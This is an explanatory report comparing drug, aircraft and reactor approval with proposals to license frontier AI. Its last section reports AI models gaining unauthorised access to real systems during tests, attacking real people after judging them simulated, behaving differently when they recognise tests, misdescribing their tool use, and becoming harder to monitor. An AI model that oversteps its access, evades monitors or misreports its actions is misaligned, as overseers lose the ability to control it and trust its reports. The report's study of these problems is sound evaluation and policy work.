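Suppose the FDA could approve a heart drug now or require another year of trials. If approved now, the drug has an 80 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives during that year and a 20 percent chance of killing 2,000 people. Approving it now would save 400 lives on average, but the official who approves it would have a one-in-five chance of being held responsible for 2,000 deaths. If the official waits and the drug turns out to be good, 1,000 people die of heart disease, and their families never learn that the drug could have saved them.

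Political incentives also favored caution at the FDA. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for holding up thalidomide. In 1974, Schmidt complained that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating the FDA's failure to approve a drug, while hearings about its approvals were too frequent to count.

Officials face more pressure to avoid delay when people can see it. In 1988, AIDS activists who knew they were ill and which drugs they were waiting for surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. User fees had a similar effect, since anyone can check whether the agency missed a deadline, and it would quickly lose fees if it did. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the damage from a careless approval is harder to measure and may take years to appear. A deadline can therefore lead officials who would otherwise favour delay to favour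 approving drugs on the last permitted day.

### Research that long trials discourage

Approval rules can also change which drugs companies try to develop, an effect that measures of review times don't capture. Budish, Roin and Williams examined this in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). A patent generally lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before human trials begin. A company therefore has about 17 years left to sell a drug without competition if the trials take three years, but about eight if they take twelve. Patent extensions restore only part of the lost time.

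Trials of drugs for advanced cancer are short because patients do not live long, so researchers can soon see whether a drug extends life. A drug that prevents cancer or treats it early might need a decade or more of trials. Budish and colleagues found that companies ran fewer trials for the kinds and stages of cancer where patients survived longer. The pattern was weaker in publicly funded research, which depends less on patents. It disappeared for blood cancers, where the FDA has long accepted blood counts and similar early measures in place of survival. The researchers estimated that American patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of this bias toward short trials.

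The FDA is only partly responsible, since patent rules and investors' impatience also contribute. Starting the period of protection at approval would remove much of the bias against drugs that take a long time to test, without weakening the tests. Still, the time needed to produce the required evidence kept companies from starting work on some drugs, which therefore never reached the agency.

### Time for evidence and time for review

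The Covid-19 vaccines are the clearest case of the FDA moving fast. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial on 27 July 2020 and applied for emergency authorisation 116 days later, on 20 November. The FDA granted it on 11 December, after a 21-day review.

The trial was quick because the disease was spreading. Among more than 40,000 volunteers, 170 had caught Covid-19 by mid-November, 162 of them in the placebo group. A trial for a rarer disease would have taken years to produce such a clear result. The companies also overlapped their trial phases and began manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked, and large government orders reduced the risk. The FDA still made them wait for a median of two months of safety data after the second dose. An emergency authorisation also requires less proof than a full approval, which this vaccine received in August 2021. *Peltzman Revisited*,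 an economic study of recent FDA reforms, concluded that the accelerated approvals of 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

The agency has since tried to shorten both stages for ordinary drugs. In June 2025 it announced a voucher meant to cut the final review from ten or twelve months to one or two for drugs that serve national priorities. Companies must submit the manufacturing details and a draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application, so the agency can do part of the review before the one or two months begin. For a drug that spends seven years in trials and ten months in review, cutting the review to two months would shorten the whole process by about 9 percent.

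According to the medical paper *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, the FDA also cut about 3,500 posts in April 2025, more than one in six, and the losses could slow reviews and weaken monitoring of drugs already on sale. The vouchers may therefore speed up a few favoured drugs while others wait longer.

In early 2026 the agency's leaders said that one good trial with supporting evidence, which had long been an option, would become the normal requirement. Skipping a second trial that would have taken years could save much more time than a voucher, but it gives up some protection. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two.

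## Did aircraft certification slow new aircraft and drones?

Certifying an airliner takes years, and the process gives manufacturers an incentive to modify old designs instead of starting new ones. Certification has become much slower since the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. But it probably did little to cause the collapse of American light-aircraft production after 1978. Its effect is easiest to see among drones, because the FAA let most small ones fly without a certificate and required one for others.

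### Three certificates and an agreed set of rules

An airliner needs three kinds of FAA certificate before it can carry passengers, as Elias explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). The type certificate approves the design. After the FAA audits the company's factory and quality controls, a production certificate lets the company build copies. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

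Certification doesn't stop a manufacturer from building and flying prototypes, since the FAA issues experimental certificates for research. The type certificate is required before sale, and Amodei copied that feature in his 2026 plan for AI.

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases. In the second, the agency and the manufacturer settle the "certification basis", the list of rules the design must meet. If the aircraft has a feature that no rule covers, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then proposes how it will prove compliance with each rule, by test, analysis or inspection, and the FAA agrees to the plan before the main tests begin. For an airliner, the rules in force on the date of application normally apply for five years, whereas reactor builders in the 1970s had no such protection from rule changes.

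The strictest rule for large aircraft covers failures that would destroy the aircraft. *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production* states that such a failure must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, and that no single fault may cause it. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year, a failure at exactly that rate would happen about once in 67 years. Nobody can measure a rate this low by testing, because one aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from component failure rates and assumptions about how pilots will respond.

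The FAA cannot check all this work itself. In 2021 its certification service had about 1,350 staff to oversee about 1,600 manufacturers, by Elias's count, and the Seattle office that mainly oversaw Boeing had about 40 staff. The agency therefore delegates many findings to the manufacturers' own employees, who act on its behalf while the manufacturers pay their salaries. The private evaluators in several AI bills would at least work for an organisation separate from the developer.

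Delegation dates from the 1920s, and a 2005 rule let the FAA delegate to whole companies. By 2021, 13 manufacturers could do type certification work on their own products, and Boeing held delegated authority for all three kinds of certificate. The FAA says it has never allowed self-certification, since it supervises the delegates and stays directly involved with new technology. It can withdraw a delegation at any time.

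### Why manufacturers keep old designs

A new type of aircraft takes five to nine years to certify, according to the FAA. A manufacturer that modifies an existing type can instead apply for an amended certificate, which typically takes three to five years. According to an Air Current article on the Boeing 777, this is faster because the company can concentrate on the parts it is changing, while much of the unchanged design keeps its earlier approval.

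The saving grows as the rules get stricter. The FAA has amended its rules for large aircraft more than 130 times since 1964, according to testimony published by the U.S. Department of Transportation. A new design has to meet the current rules, but an old one can keep features that the FAA would no longer accept in a new aircraft. Stricter rules can therefore keep older, less safe features in production for longer.

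Boeing won the first type certificate for the 737 in 1967 and had it amended about a dozen times over the next five decades, partly to avoid certifying a new design. Airlines also already owned 737 spare parts and employed 737 pilots, and a new aircraft would have cost Boeing billions of dollars more to design. Airbus also chose in 2010 to put new engines on its A320 rather than design a new aircraft. American Airlines ordered the new Airbus in July 2011, and within weeks Boeing dropped the idea of an all-new aircraft, which it could not have had ready in time even with quick certification.

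### The 737 MAX

Boeing applied for an amended certificate for the 737 MAX in January 2012. The MAX had larger engines, which Boeing had to mount farther forward on the wing. In some manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up, so the aircraft would not have met the FAA's handling rules. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

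MCAS read the nose's angle from one sensor, although the aircraft carried two. A rule against single faults should have prevented this, but that rule and the one-in-a-billion standard applied only to failures classed as catastrophic. Boeing had put an MCAS failure in a milder class because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

Boeing also changed the design late. The MAX first flew in January 2016, and in March Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. In September, the FAA delegated approval of the flight control computer, including the MCAS logic, to Boeing. The agency issued the amended certificate in March 2017.

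Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining their pilots. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if 737 pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS, so most crews had never heard of it.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS pushed it down again each time the pilots pulled it up. The FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure for this to their flight manuals. In an analysis finished that November, the agency estimated an expected death rate of 2.68 per million flight hours, 27 times its limit, and predicted about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change the software. It judged that the new procedure would control the risk until July 2019.

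An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA, which acted on 13 March. American airlines could not fly the MAX again until November 2020, after Boeing had rewritten the software.

Investigators disagreed about how much the certification system was to blame. A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation found the system generally rigorous and recommended keeping delegation. It concluded that a full new type certificate would not have brought more scrutiny or a safer aircraft. Democratic staff of the House transportation committee called the FAA's review grossly insufficient. The department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process had left the agency with a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. FAA engineers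 did not see a full account of how MCAS worked until January 2019, almost two years after the agency certified the aircraft.

Delegation was a large part of the problem, because it let a late and dangerous change pass without close study by anyone independent of Boeing. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's delegated staff, almost 40 percent of respondents reported feeling undue pressure. Deception by Boeing employees also contributed. The company admitted in January 2021 that they had misled the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. A larger FAA team that relied on the same false information might have missed the danger too. *House Report 116-579* lists pilot training and cockpit automation among the other contributing factors.

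### The reform law

For years Congress had pushed the FAA to delegate more and work faster. A 2018 law required the agency to set targets for streamlining certification. In December 2020 the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act repealed those targets and banned bonuses to FAA staff for meeting certification schedules. By contrast, the 1992 drug user-fee law tied the FDA's income to its deadlines.

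The FAA must now approve each person at a manufacturer who acts on its behalf, and it is illegal for a manager to harass or threaten them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical details of their designs or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The agency may not delegate a safety assessment until it has checked the assessment's assumptions about pilots. It must also do its own review of any pilot training that a manufacturer proposes for a new airliner, according to the text of the law published by govinfo.

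These changes seem to have slowed certification. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from the other MAX models. The MAX 8 received its certificate 14 months after its first flight. The MAX 7, a shorter version, first flew in March 2018 and received its certificate only in the third quarter of 2026, more than eight years later. The longer MAX 10 followed in October, as BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026) reports. Airlines should get their first MAX 10s in 2027, according to *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10* (Vasile, 2026).

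Safety rules caused only part of the delay. The grounding and the pandemic accounted for some of it, and in 2023 Boeing found that the engines' anti-icing system could overheat and damage the casing, a flaw that took years to fix. The 2020 law would have added more delay. From the end of December 2022, it barred the FAA from certifying aircraft without a modern cockpit alerting system, which neither model had. Congress waived that requirement just after the deadline, on condition that Boeing add other safety features to every MAX at its own expense.

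The FAA has also used its control over production. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. The agency then limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The limit was binding, although Boeing had trouble reaching even 38 a month. In 2026 Boeing failed to raise output from 42 to 47 a month because it could not make wings fast enough.

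### The Boeing 777X

The 777X is a larger version of the 777, with new wings and engines. Boeing launched it in 2013, before the 737 MAX crashes, and most of its certification came after them.

| Date of estimate | First delivery then expected | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2020 | – |
| 2019 | 2021 | Engine parts wore out too soon; trouble assembling the wing |
| 2020 | 2022 | MAX grounding and the pandemic |
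| January 2021 | Late 2023 | Tougher certification requirements; weak demand |
| April 2022 | 2025 | More time needed for certification |
| October 2024 | 2026 | Cracks in engine mountings; a strike |
| October 2025 | 2027 | Certification work behind schedule |

Aviation Week's *Boeing 777X In Numbers* attributes the early delays to flight control changes requested by Europe's regulator and to a December 2020 incident in which the nose of a test aircraft moved up or down without a command from the pilots. Before the MAX crashes, European officials had generally accepted the FAA's judgement of American aircraft. The FAA also had doubts about the aircraft's "design maturity", according to FLYING. It did not let its pilots begin the official certification flights until July 2024, four and a half years after the first flight. The original 777 received its certificate ten months after its first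 flight.

Boeing had recorded $15 billion in charges on the 777X by late 2025, DW reports. In September 2026 GE Aerospace, which makes the plane's engine, was waiting for the FAA to certify a redesigned seal, but its finance chief still expected the 777X to enter service in 2027, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*. By November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described certification as heading for another delay.

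The engine and wing problems came before any change in the FAA's behaviour, and cracked mountings would have grounded the test aircraft under any regulator. Closer scrutiny probably delayed the programme by some years after 2020, but how many is unclear from the published record. It also reduced the advantage of modifying an old type. Boeing has spent longer on this amended certificate than the FAA says a new type usually needs.

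### The collapse of light-aircraft production

American manufacturers delivered 17,811 general-aviation aircraft in 1978, most of them small propeller planes for private owners and flying schools. In 1994 they delivered 928. The table uses counts from the manufacturers' trade association, which include business jets.

| Year | Aircraft delivered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 17,811 | Peak of the modern market |
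| 1982 | 4,266 | Recession and very high interest rates |
| 1986 | 1,495 | Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft |
| 1994 | 928 | Congress limited manufacturers' liability |
| 2000 | 2,816 | Cessna back in production |

A type certificate normally remains valid indefinitely, so a company can keep building an approved design without certifying it again. Cessna had held the certificate for its most popular model, the four-seat 172, since 1955. Critics of the FAA sometimes blame the cost of certification for slowing new aircraft, but the cost of a new certificate was not why Cessna stopped building the 172 in 1986.

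Weak demand explains the first part of the fall. Production dropped by three quarters between 1978 and 1982, while the US prime lending rate passed 20 percent and fuel prices rose. Congress also stopped paying for veterans' flying lessons. Buyers could instead choose cheap used aircraft from the boom, since a well-kept light aircraft lasts for decades.

The economy recovered in 1983 but aircraft production did not, and lawsuits are the better explanation for that. The industry's payments on claims rose from about $24 million a year in the late 1970s to more than $200 million in the mid-1980s. Beech, one of the three largest manufacturers, studied 203 crashes of its aircraft between 1983 and 1986. Federal investigators had blamed none of them on design or manufacture, yet each led to a claim that the aircraft was defective. The cases cost Beech an average of $530,000 each.

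Falling sales raised the cost of lawsuits per new aircraft. Suppose a manufacturer pays $20 million a year in claims over all the aircraft it has ever sold. To cover them, it must add $2,500 to the price of each new aircraft if it sells 8,000 a year, but $40,000 if sales fall to 500, and the higher price drives away more buyers. The recession and the lawsuits worsened each other's effects, so the blame can't be simply divided between them.

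The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 tested the liability explanation. It barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over light aircraft and parts more than 18 years old. Cessna had promised to resume production if the bill passed, and it resumed within three years. Deliveries tripled by 2000 but were still less than a sixth of their 1978 level. The whole economy was also booming in that period, so the law was not the only cause of the increase.

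Certification had more influence on which aircraft people could buy. In the 1990s a flying school's new trainer usually had an airframe and engine designed in the 1950s or 1960s. Amateurs who built aircraft from kits had more modern choices, because a home-built aircraft needs no type certificate. The number of amateur builders grew while factory production shrank. But the buyer of a kit is legally the aircraft's builder, which protects the seller from many lawsuits, so the popularity of kits does not show how much certification mattered compared with liability.

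A better test came in 2004, when the FAA created a light-sport category for two-seat aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds. These aircraft need no type certificate. Instead, the manufacturer declares that they meet a standard written by the industry. Cessna designed one, the Skycatcher, and had it built in China. It raised the price from about $110,000 to $150,000, sold fewer than 200 and dropped the aircraft in 2013. Removing the certificate requirement did not make small factory-built aircraft cheap enough for sales to return to their 1978 level.

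In 2013, Congress asked for easier certification of other small aircraft. The FAA's new rules took effect in 2017 and cover aircraft with up to 19 passenger seats. They replaced many detailed specifications with safety goals that a manufacturer can meet through approved industry standards. Supporters had promised twice the safety at half the cost. Worldwide deliveries of piston-engined aircraft rose from about 1,100 in 2017 to about 1,800 in 2024. But much of the total was old designs such as the 172, which already had certificates, so the new rules cannot have done much for them. Flying schools were buying these aircraft because airlines needed pilots.

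In July 2025 the FAA greatly expanded the light-sport category. It replaced the weight limit with a limit on stalling speed, the speed below which a wing no longer provides enough lift, and allowed up to four seats. Many aircraft the size of a Cessna 172 could qualify and be sold without a type certificate. The manufacturing part of the rule took effect in July 2026, too recently to affect production. If certification was the main obstacle, modern four-seaters should appear at much lower prices over the next few years.

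### Drones with and without certificates

The FAA at first treated a commercial drone like any other aircraft. A photographer paid to film a house from the air needed an aircraft with an airworthiness certificate, which no ordinary drone had. In 2012, Congress let the agency grant exemptions. The FAA granted the first ones to film companies in September 2014 and issued more than 5,000 over the next two years, but each applicant had to wait while officials reviewed its case.

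In August 2016, a general rule called Part 107 replaced most of this work. Anyone who passes a written test may fly a drone of less than 55 pounds commercially, normally below 400 feet and within sight. The drone needs no type certificate. In 2021 the FAA amended the rule to allow some flights at night and over people, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. By 2025, more than 400,000 people held a Part 107 pilot's certificate.

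Matternet, a California company, applied in 2018 for a type certificate for its M2, a drone that carries up to four pounds of medical samples and similar cargo. The FAA had no standards for such an aircraft, so it had to write them while Matternet tested the drone. In September 2022, the company received the first standard type certificate for a non-military drone. In the same period, DJI, the largest drone maker, released at least five new models in the United States, none of which needed FAA design approval.

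This comparison exaggerates the effect of certification. A DJI pilot can see the drone and keep it away from people, while the M2 was meant to make regular flights over a city, where a failure is more likely to hurt someone. Matternet also did not have to wait four years to do business. UPS began flying the M2 for a North Carolina hospital in 2019, with special permission. Wing, a sister company of Google, started home deliveries in Virginia the same year under an exemption, without a type certificate. For delivery drones, the alternative to certification was a case-by-case permit, and companies that used permits started years earlier.

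Those permits have not produced a large industry. FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* reports that the agency had certificated seven drone delivery carriers by the end of 2025. Farmers and crop-spraying firms had more than 2,000 approved drone operations, although their drones usually fly over fields and close to the operator.

The main legal obstacle to drone delivery is the requirement that operators keep their drones in sight. An FAA advisory committee began work on a rule for flights beyond that range in 2021, and the agency published its proposal, Part 108, in August 2025. The proposal would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, and manufacturers would declare that their drones met industry standards instead of applying for type certificates. Companies could fly regular routes without the individual waivers they need now, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains.

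President Trump had ordered the FAA to finish its Part 108 drone rule by 1 February 2026, but the agency missed the date. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, attributes the delay to a dispute about right of way, because the proposal would sometimes require crewed aircraft to give way to drones. By AirData's count, more than half of the nearly 3,100 public comments concerned right of way. The FAA reopened comments on the issue in January and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way later that summer.

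The argument over right of way explains the delay of the last few months, but not why the FAA took four years to publish a proposal. For most of those four years, a delivery company with a safe drone had no standard it could meet to get general permission. The lack of a standard delayed the industry more than Matternet's tests did.

### Air taxis

Joby and Archer, two California companies, are developing electric aircraft that take off like helicopters and cruise on wings. Joby agreed on a certification basis with the FAA in 2020, under the rules for small aeroplanes. In 2022 the agency decided to treat such aircraft as a special class instead. It published the final criteria for Joby's aircraft in March 2024 and for Archer's in May, and it issued rules for training pilots of such aircraft that October. A certification basis is supposed to protect manufacturers from such changes, but it gave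 less protection to an aircraft that fitted no existing category.

Both companies had told investors that they would carry paying passengers in 2024, and neither had a type certificate by the end of 2025. They would have been late even if the rules had never changed, because their aircraft were not ready in 2024. Joby first completed the full transition from vertical to forward flight with a pilot aboard in 2025, and that November it was still doing ground tests on the first aircraft it had built for FAA pilots to fly.

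China moved faster with a simpler aircraft. Its regulator accepted EHang's application for a pilotless two-seat electric aircraft in January 2021 and issued a type certificate in October 2023. The company then waited until March 2025 for permission to carry paying passengers, and began with short sightseeing flights.

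## Do these three records tell us anything about AI?

The records of reactors, medicines and aircraft are a good guide to what makes licensing slow, and an AI agency could avoid some of the same mistakes. They are little help in estimating how much an AI licence would improve safety, because nobody can yet test a model as reliably as a clinical trial tests a drug.

### What the delays depended on

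In all three industries, delay depended on the stage at which companies needed approval, how long it took to produce the required evidence, whether standards changed during the work, and whether the agency faced deadlines.

| | Reactors | Medicines | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the gate stood | Before construction, and usually again before operation | Before the first human trial, and again before sale | Before sale; prototypes can fly earlier |
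| Time to produce the evidence | Years of design and safety analysis | Usually years of trials; months for the Covid-19 vaccines | Much of the five to nine years that a new type takes |
| Did standards move? | Often in the 1970s, even during construction | Proof of effectiveness required from 1962 | Normally fixed for five years for an airliner; changed midway for air taxis |
| Deadlines for the agency | 18 months under a 2025 order; recent reviews met it | Six to twelve months since 1992; waits fell by more than half | Congress repealed speed targets in 2020; certification slowed |

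Producing the evidence usually took longer than the official review. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that the main cost of approval is the experiments a regulator requires rather than its decision. A law requiring a decision on an AI model within 30 days would therefore settle little about how long approval takes until officials had said which tests the developer must finish first.

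Three industries are too few to show how much each factor mattered, especially because several factors often changed at once, as in drug regulation after 1992.

An AI agency would probably have most trouble with changing standards. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls testing before release "a moving target" because capabilities change so quickly, and adds that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than in medicine or aviation. Many tests would become useless if the agency left them unchanged for five years, but if it revised them every few months, developers could have to redo work midway, as utilities did when they had to rebuild half-finished reactors. Because a training run takes weeks or months, the agency could set the tests for each model when training starts and update them for the next one.

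### What drug approval takes for granted

Carpenter and Ezell argue that in approval regulation, the powers to require tests and to refuse permission strengthen each other. Companies test more because they can't sell without permission, and officials can dictate how to test because they need the results to decide. A drug company also has reason to behave well, since the same officials will judge its next product. That incentive should be strong for an AI developer that needs a new approval every few months.

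The system works for drugs because officials can identify the product and the company, know which harms to look for, and can see the trials. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, for example, so they can measure it and estimate how likely it is. Insurers also make it hard to sell a drug in secret, since they generally pay only for recognised products.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI meets these conditions poorly because a model is hard to define as a product, its harms are deeply uncertain, its risks can spread, and it can be dangerous before release.

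### A model that changes every month

Developers update their models, and customers can change what a model does by connecting it to other software, so it is hard to say when a model has become a new product. Doctors can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because the patients all took the same drug, but incident reports about different versions of a model are harder to combine.

Aircraft look much simpler to license than AI models, because a type certificate covers a fixed design. If Tamarisk, the invented developer, updated its model every month and each update needed a 60-day review, its customers would always be about two versions behind. If the agency exempted small updates, twelve of them could add up to a model that nobody had reviewed.

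Aviation regulators have faced a slower version of the problem of frequent updates, because Boeing has repeatedly changed the 737. Licensing is still possible when AI models are updated often, but the law needs a better trigger for a new review than a change in version number. It could require a review after a set amount of further training, or when a model's scores on dangerous tasks rise.

An approval could also state what would end it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends this for safety cases. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers replied that developers are working to add many of those abilities because they make models more useful, so the argument should specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

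### A model with no single use

A company that wants to sell a blood-pressure drug can compare patients who take it with patients who take a placebo. Tamarisk's model might write wedding speeches, check accounts and find security flaws, and no single trial could measure whether its benefits outweigh its harms overall. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes too, so the contrast is not absolute, but they are trained and can be sued for their mistakes.

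Carpenter and Ezell's deeper worry is that officials may be unable to estimate how likely a harm is, or even to imagine it. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. Attempts to provoke bad behaviour from an AI model have the same weakness, because testers mostly try what they have already thought of.

A licensing law can avoid part of this problem by covering only a few dangers, such as the four named in Amodei's plan. The agency would check whether Tamarisk's model helps beginners make biological weapons, and could ignore its use for writing wedding speeches. This makes the agency's task manageable, but the law would not cover any danger that Congress did not foresee.

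Even for a known danger, the agency would need to decide how much risk is acceptable. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. No major jurisdiction has chosen an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), and some uses have no accident record from which to derive one. The July FRONTIER Act specifies how many casualties make a catastrophe, but not how unlikely one must be. Without an agreed limit, two honest officials could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

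### Copied weights and reactors

If the NRC finds a nuclear plant unsafe, it can order the operator to shut it down. But once an AI developer has published a model's weights or a thief has taken them, withdrawing the developer's licence doesn't stop other people from running copies. Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules would matter far more for AI than for medicines, both because models can be copied and because developers could move to countries with weaker rules.

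Other companies can also build an equivalent model, and some release open-weight models, which anyone can download. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If American officials kept a skilled hacking model off the market, a similar one might be free to download within a year. The delay would still be useful if defenders used it to fix software.

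The nuclear comparison works better for the training run. Like a reactor, a frontier training run needs a large and expensive site, and Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the companies supplying the computing power could detect the run. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey, reports that researchers who study domestic AI regulation are "quite optimistic" about borrowing from nuclear safety. They have good reason to be if the rules apply before a dangerous file exists. For example, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares the safety features that the NRC requires in reactors with protection against model theft and with air-gapping (keeping computers disconnected from outside networks).

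### Danger before release

An unreleased AI model can be stolen, and it can also do harm while its developer is testing it, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually threatens nobody. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In October 2026, AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks were emerging earlier, during development.

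A licence required only for release, like the FAA's type certificate, would have come too late to prevent the Opus 4.6 incident. The FDA's control over human trials is a better precedent. An AI agency could check that a test site was sealed off before a developer ran dangerous tests there and suspend the tests after an accident, much as the FDA does with a clinical hold. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether large training runs, major modifications and the operation of large data centres should need approval too.

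### Can a test result justify a licence?

The FDA sees a company's trial results on roughly the same schedule as the company does. Outside reviewers of AI models often see much less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an independent evaluator, had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR expected different terms in future. A licensing law could give officials access to the models and the test records.

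Models often recognise tests, a harder problem that better access would not solve. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own earlier work came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of records from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. In a drug trial, a patient's liver does not function better because it is being tested, but a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with customers.

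Recognising a test does not prove that a model acts differently because of it, and the size of the effect is mostly unknown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) discusses Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal workings. Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43 percent of audit records, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. But it gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour had changed, or in which direction. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in one set of tests. The cause may have been better training, or the models may have known they were being tested. A licensing agency would have to make decisions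 before such questions were settled.

Officials also can't simply subtract the effect of a model's awareness that it is being tested from its score. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six approaches to measuring this awareness in open models and found that their results barely correlated. Oversight after release may not make up for this problem either. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected.

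More realistic tests help. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled these simulations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real conversations. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations had correctly predicted the direction 84 percent of the time. This method is the closest AI testing comes to a clinical trial, because it samples ordinary use.

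The method still greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system, which engineers may be able to remove. Rare disasters are a harder problem to fix. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one failure. An agency would also need the developer's private conversation data, since public data gave less accurate predictions.

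A bad result is therefore better evidence than a good one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a July 2026 security test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. OpenAI has already shelved one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and respected limits on its permissions, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026).

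*The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating the mere existence of a test result as sufficient evidence of safety. Failing an existing test can justify refusing a licence, but a pass alone is too weak to justify granting one. An agency would also need safeguards that work even if the model misbehaves, such as limits on what the model can access and the ability to shut it down quickly.

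### Which lessons carry over

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The FDA began without the conditions it now relies on. The 1906 drug law only let the government act against medicines already on sale, and later approval requirements depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics. Registration and incident reports could similarly help AI regulators learn what to measure before they have to approve anything. *Certified Safe*, which favours approval regulation more strongly, also lists measures that should come first. Weak rules abroad need not lower standards, either. Europe once regulated medicines less strictly than the United States but later moved toward the American approach.

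The drawback of learning gradually is that regulators may learn only after a catastrophe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that drug approval became compulsory only after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is more encouraging, because industry leaders campaigned for the 1926 law that introduced some certification. But drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and AI regulators may have much less time. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped create modern AI, called for FDA-style approval (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). Hinton guessed that the situation could be far worse within a year or two. Carpenter and Ezell accept that the most catastrophic risks may call for strict rules from the start.

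The administrative lessons carry over best. An AI agency would need enough reviewers, clear standards before the expensive work begins, and rules that stay fixed for each application. It could also copy the system for reporting drugs' side effects, which *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends as a model for monitoring AI after release.

The case for deadlines applies only partly to AI. The FDA can withdraw a drug that it approved too hastily, and an AI agency could order a company to stop offering a model over the internet. But the agency could not recall weights that thousands of people had already downloaded, so a company should not automatically get permission to publish weights when the agency misses a deadline.

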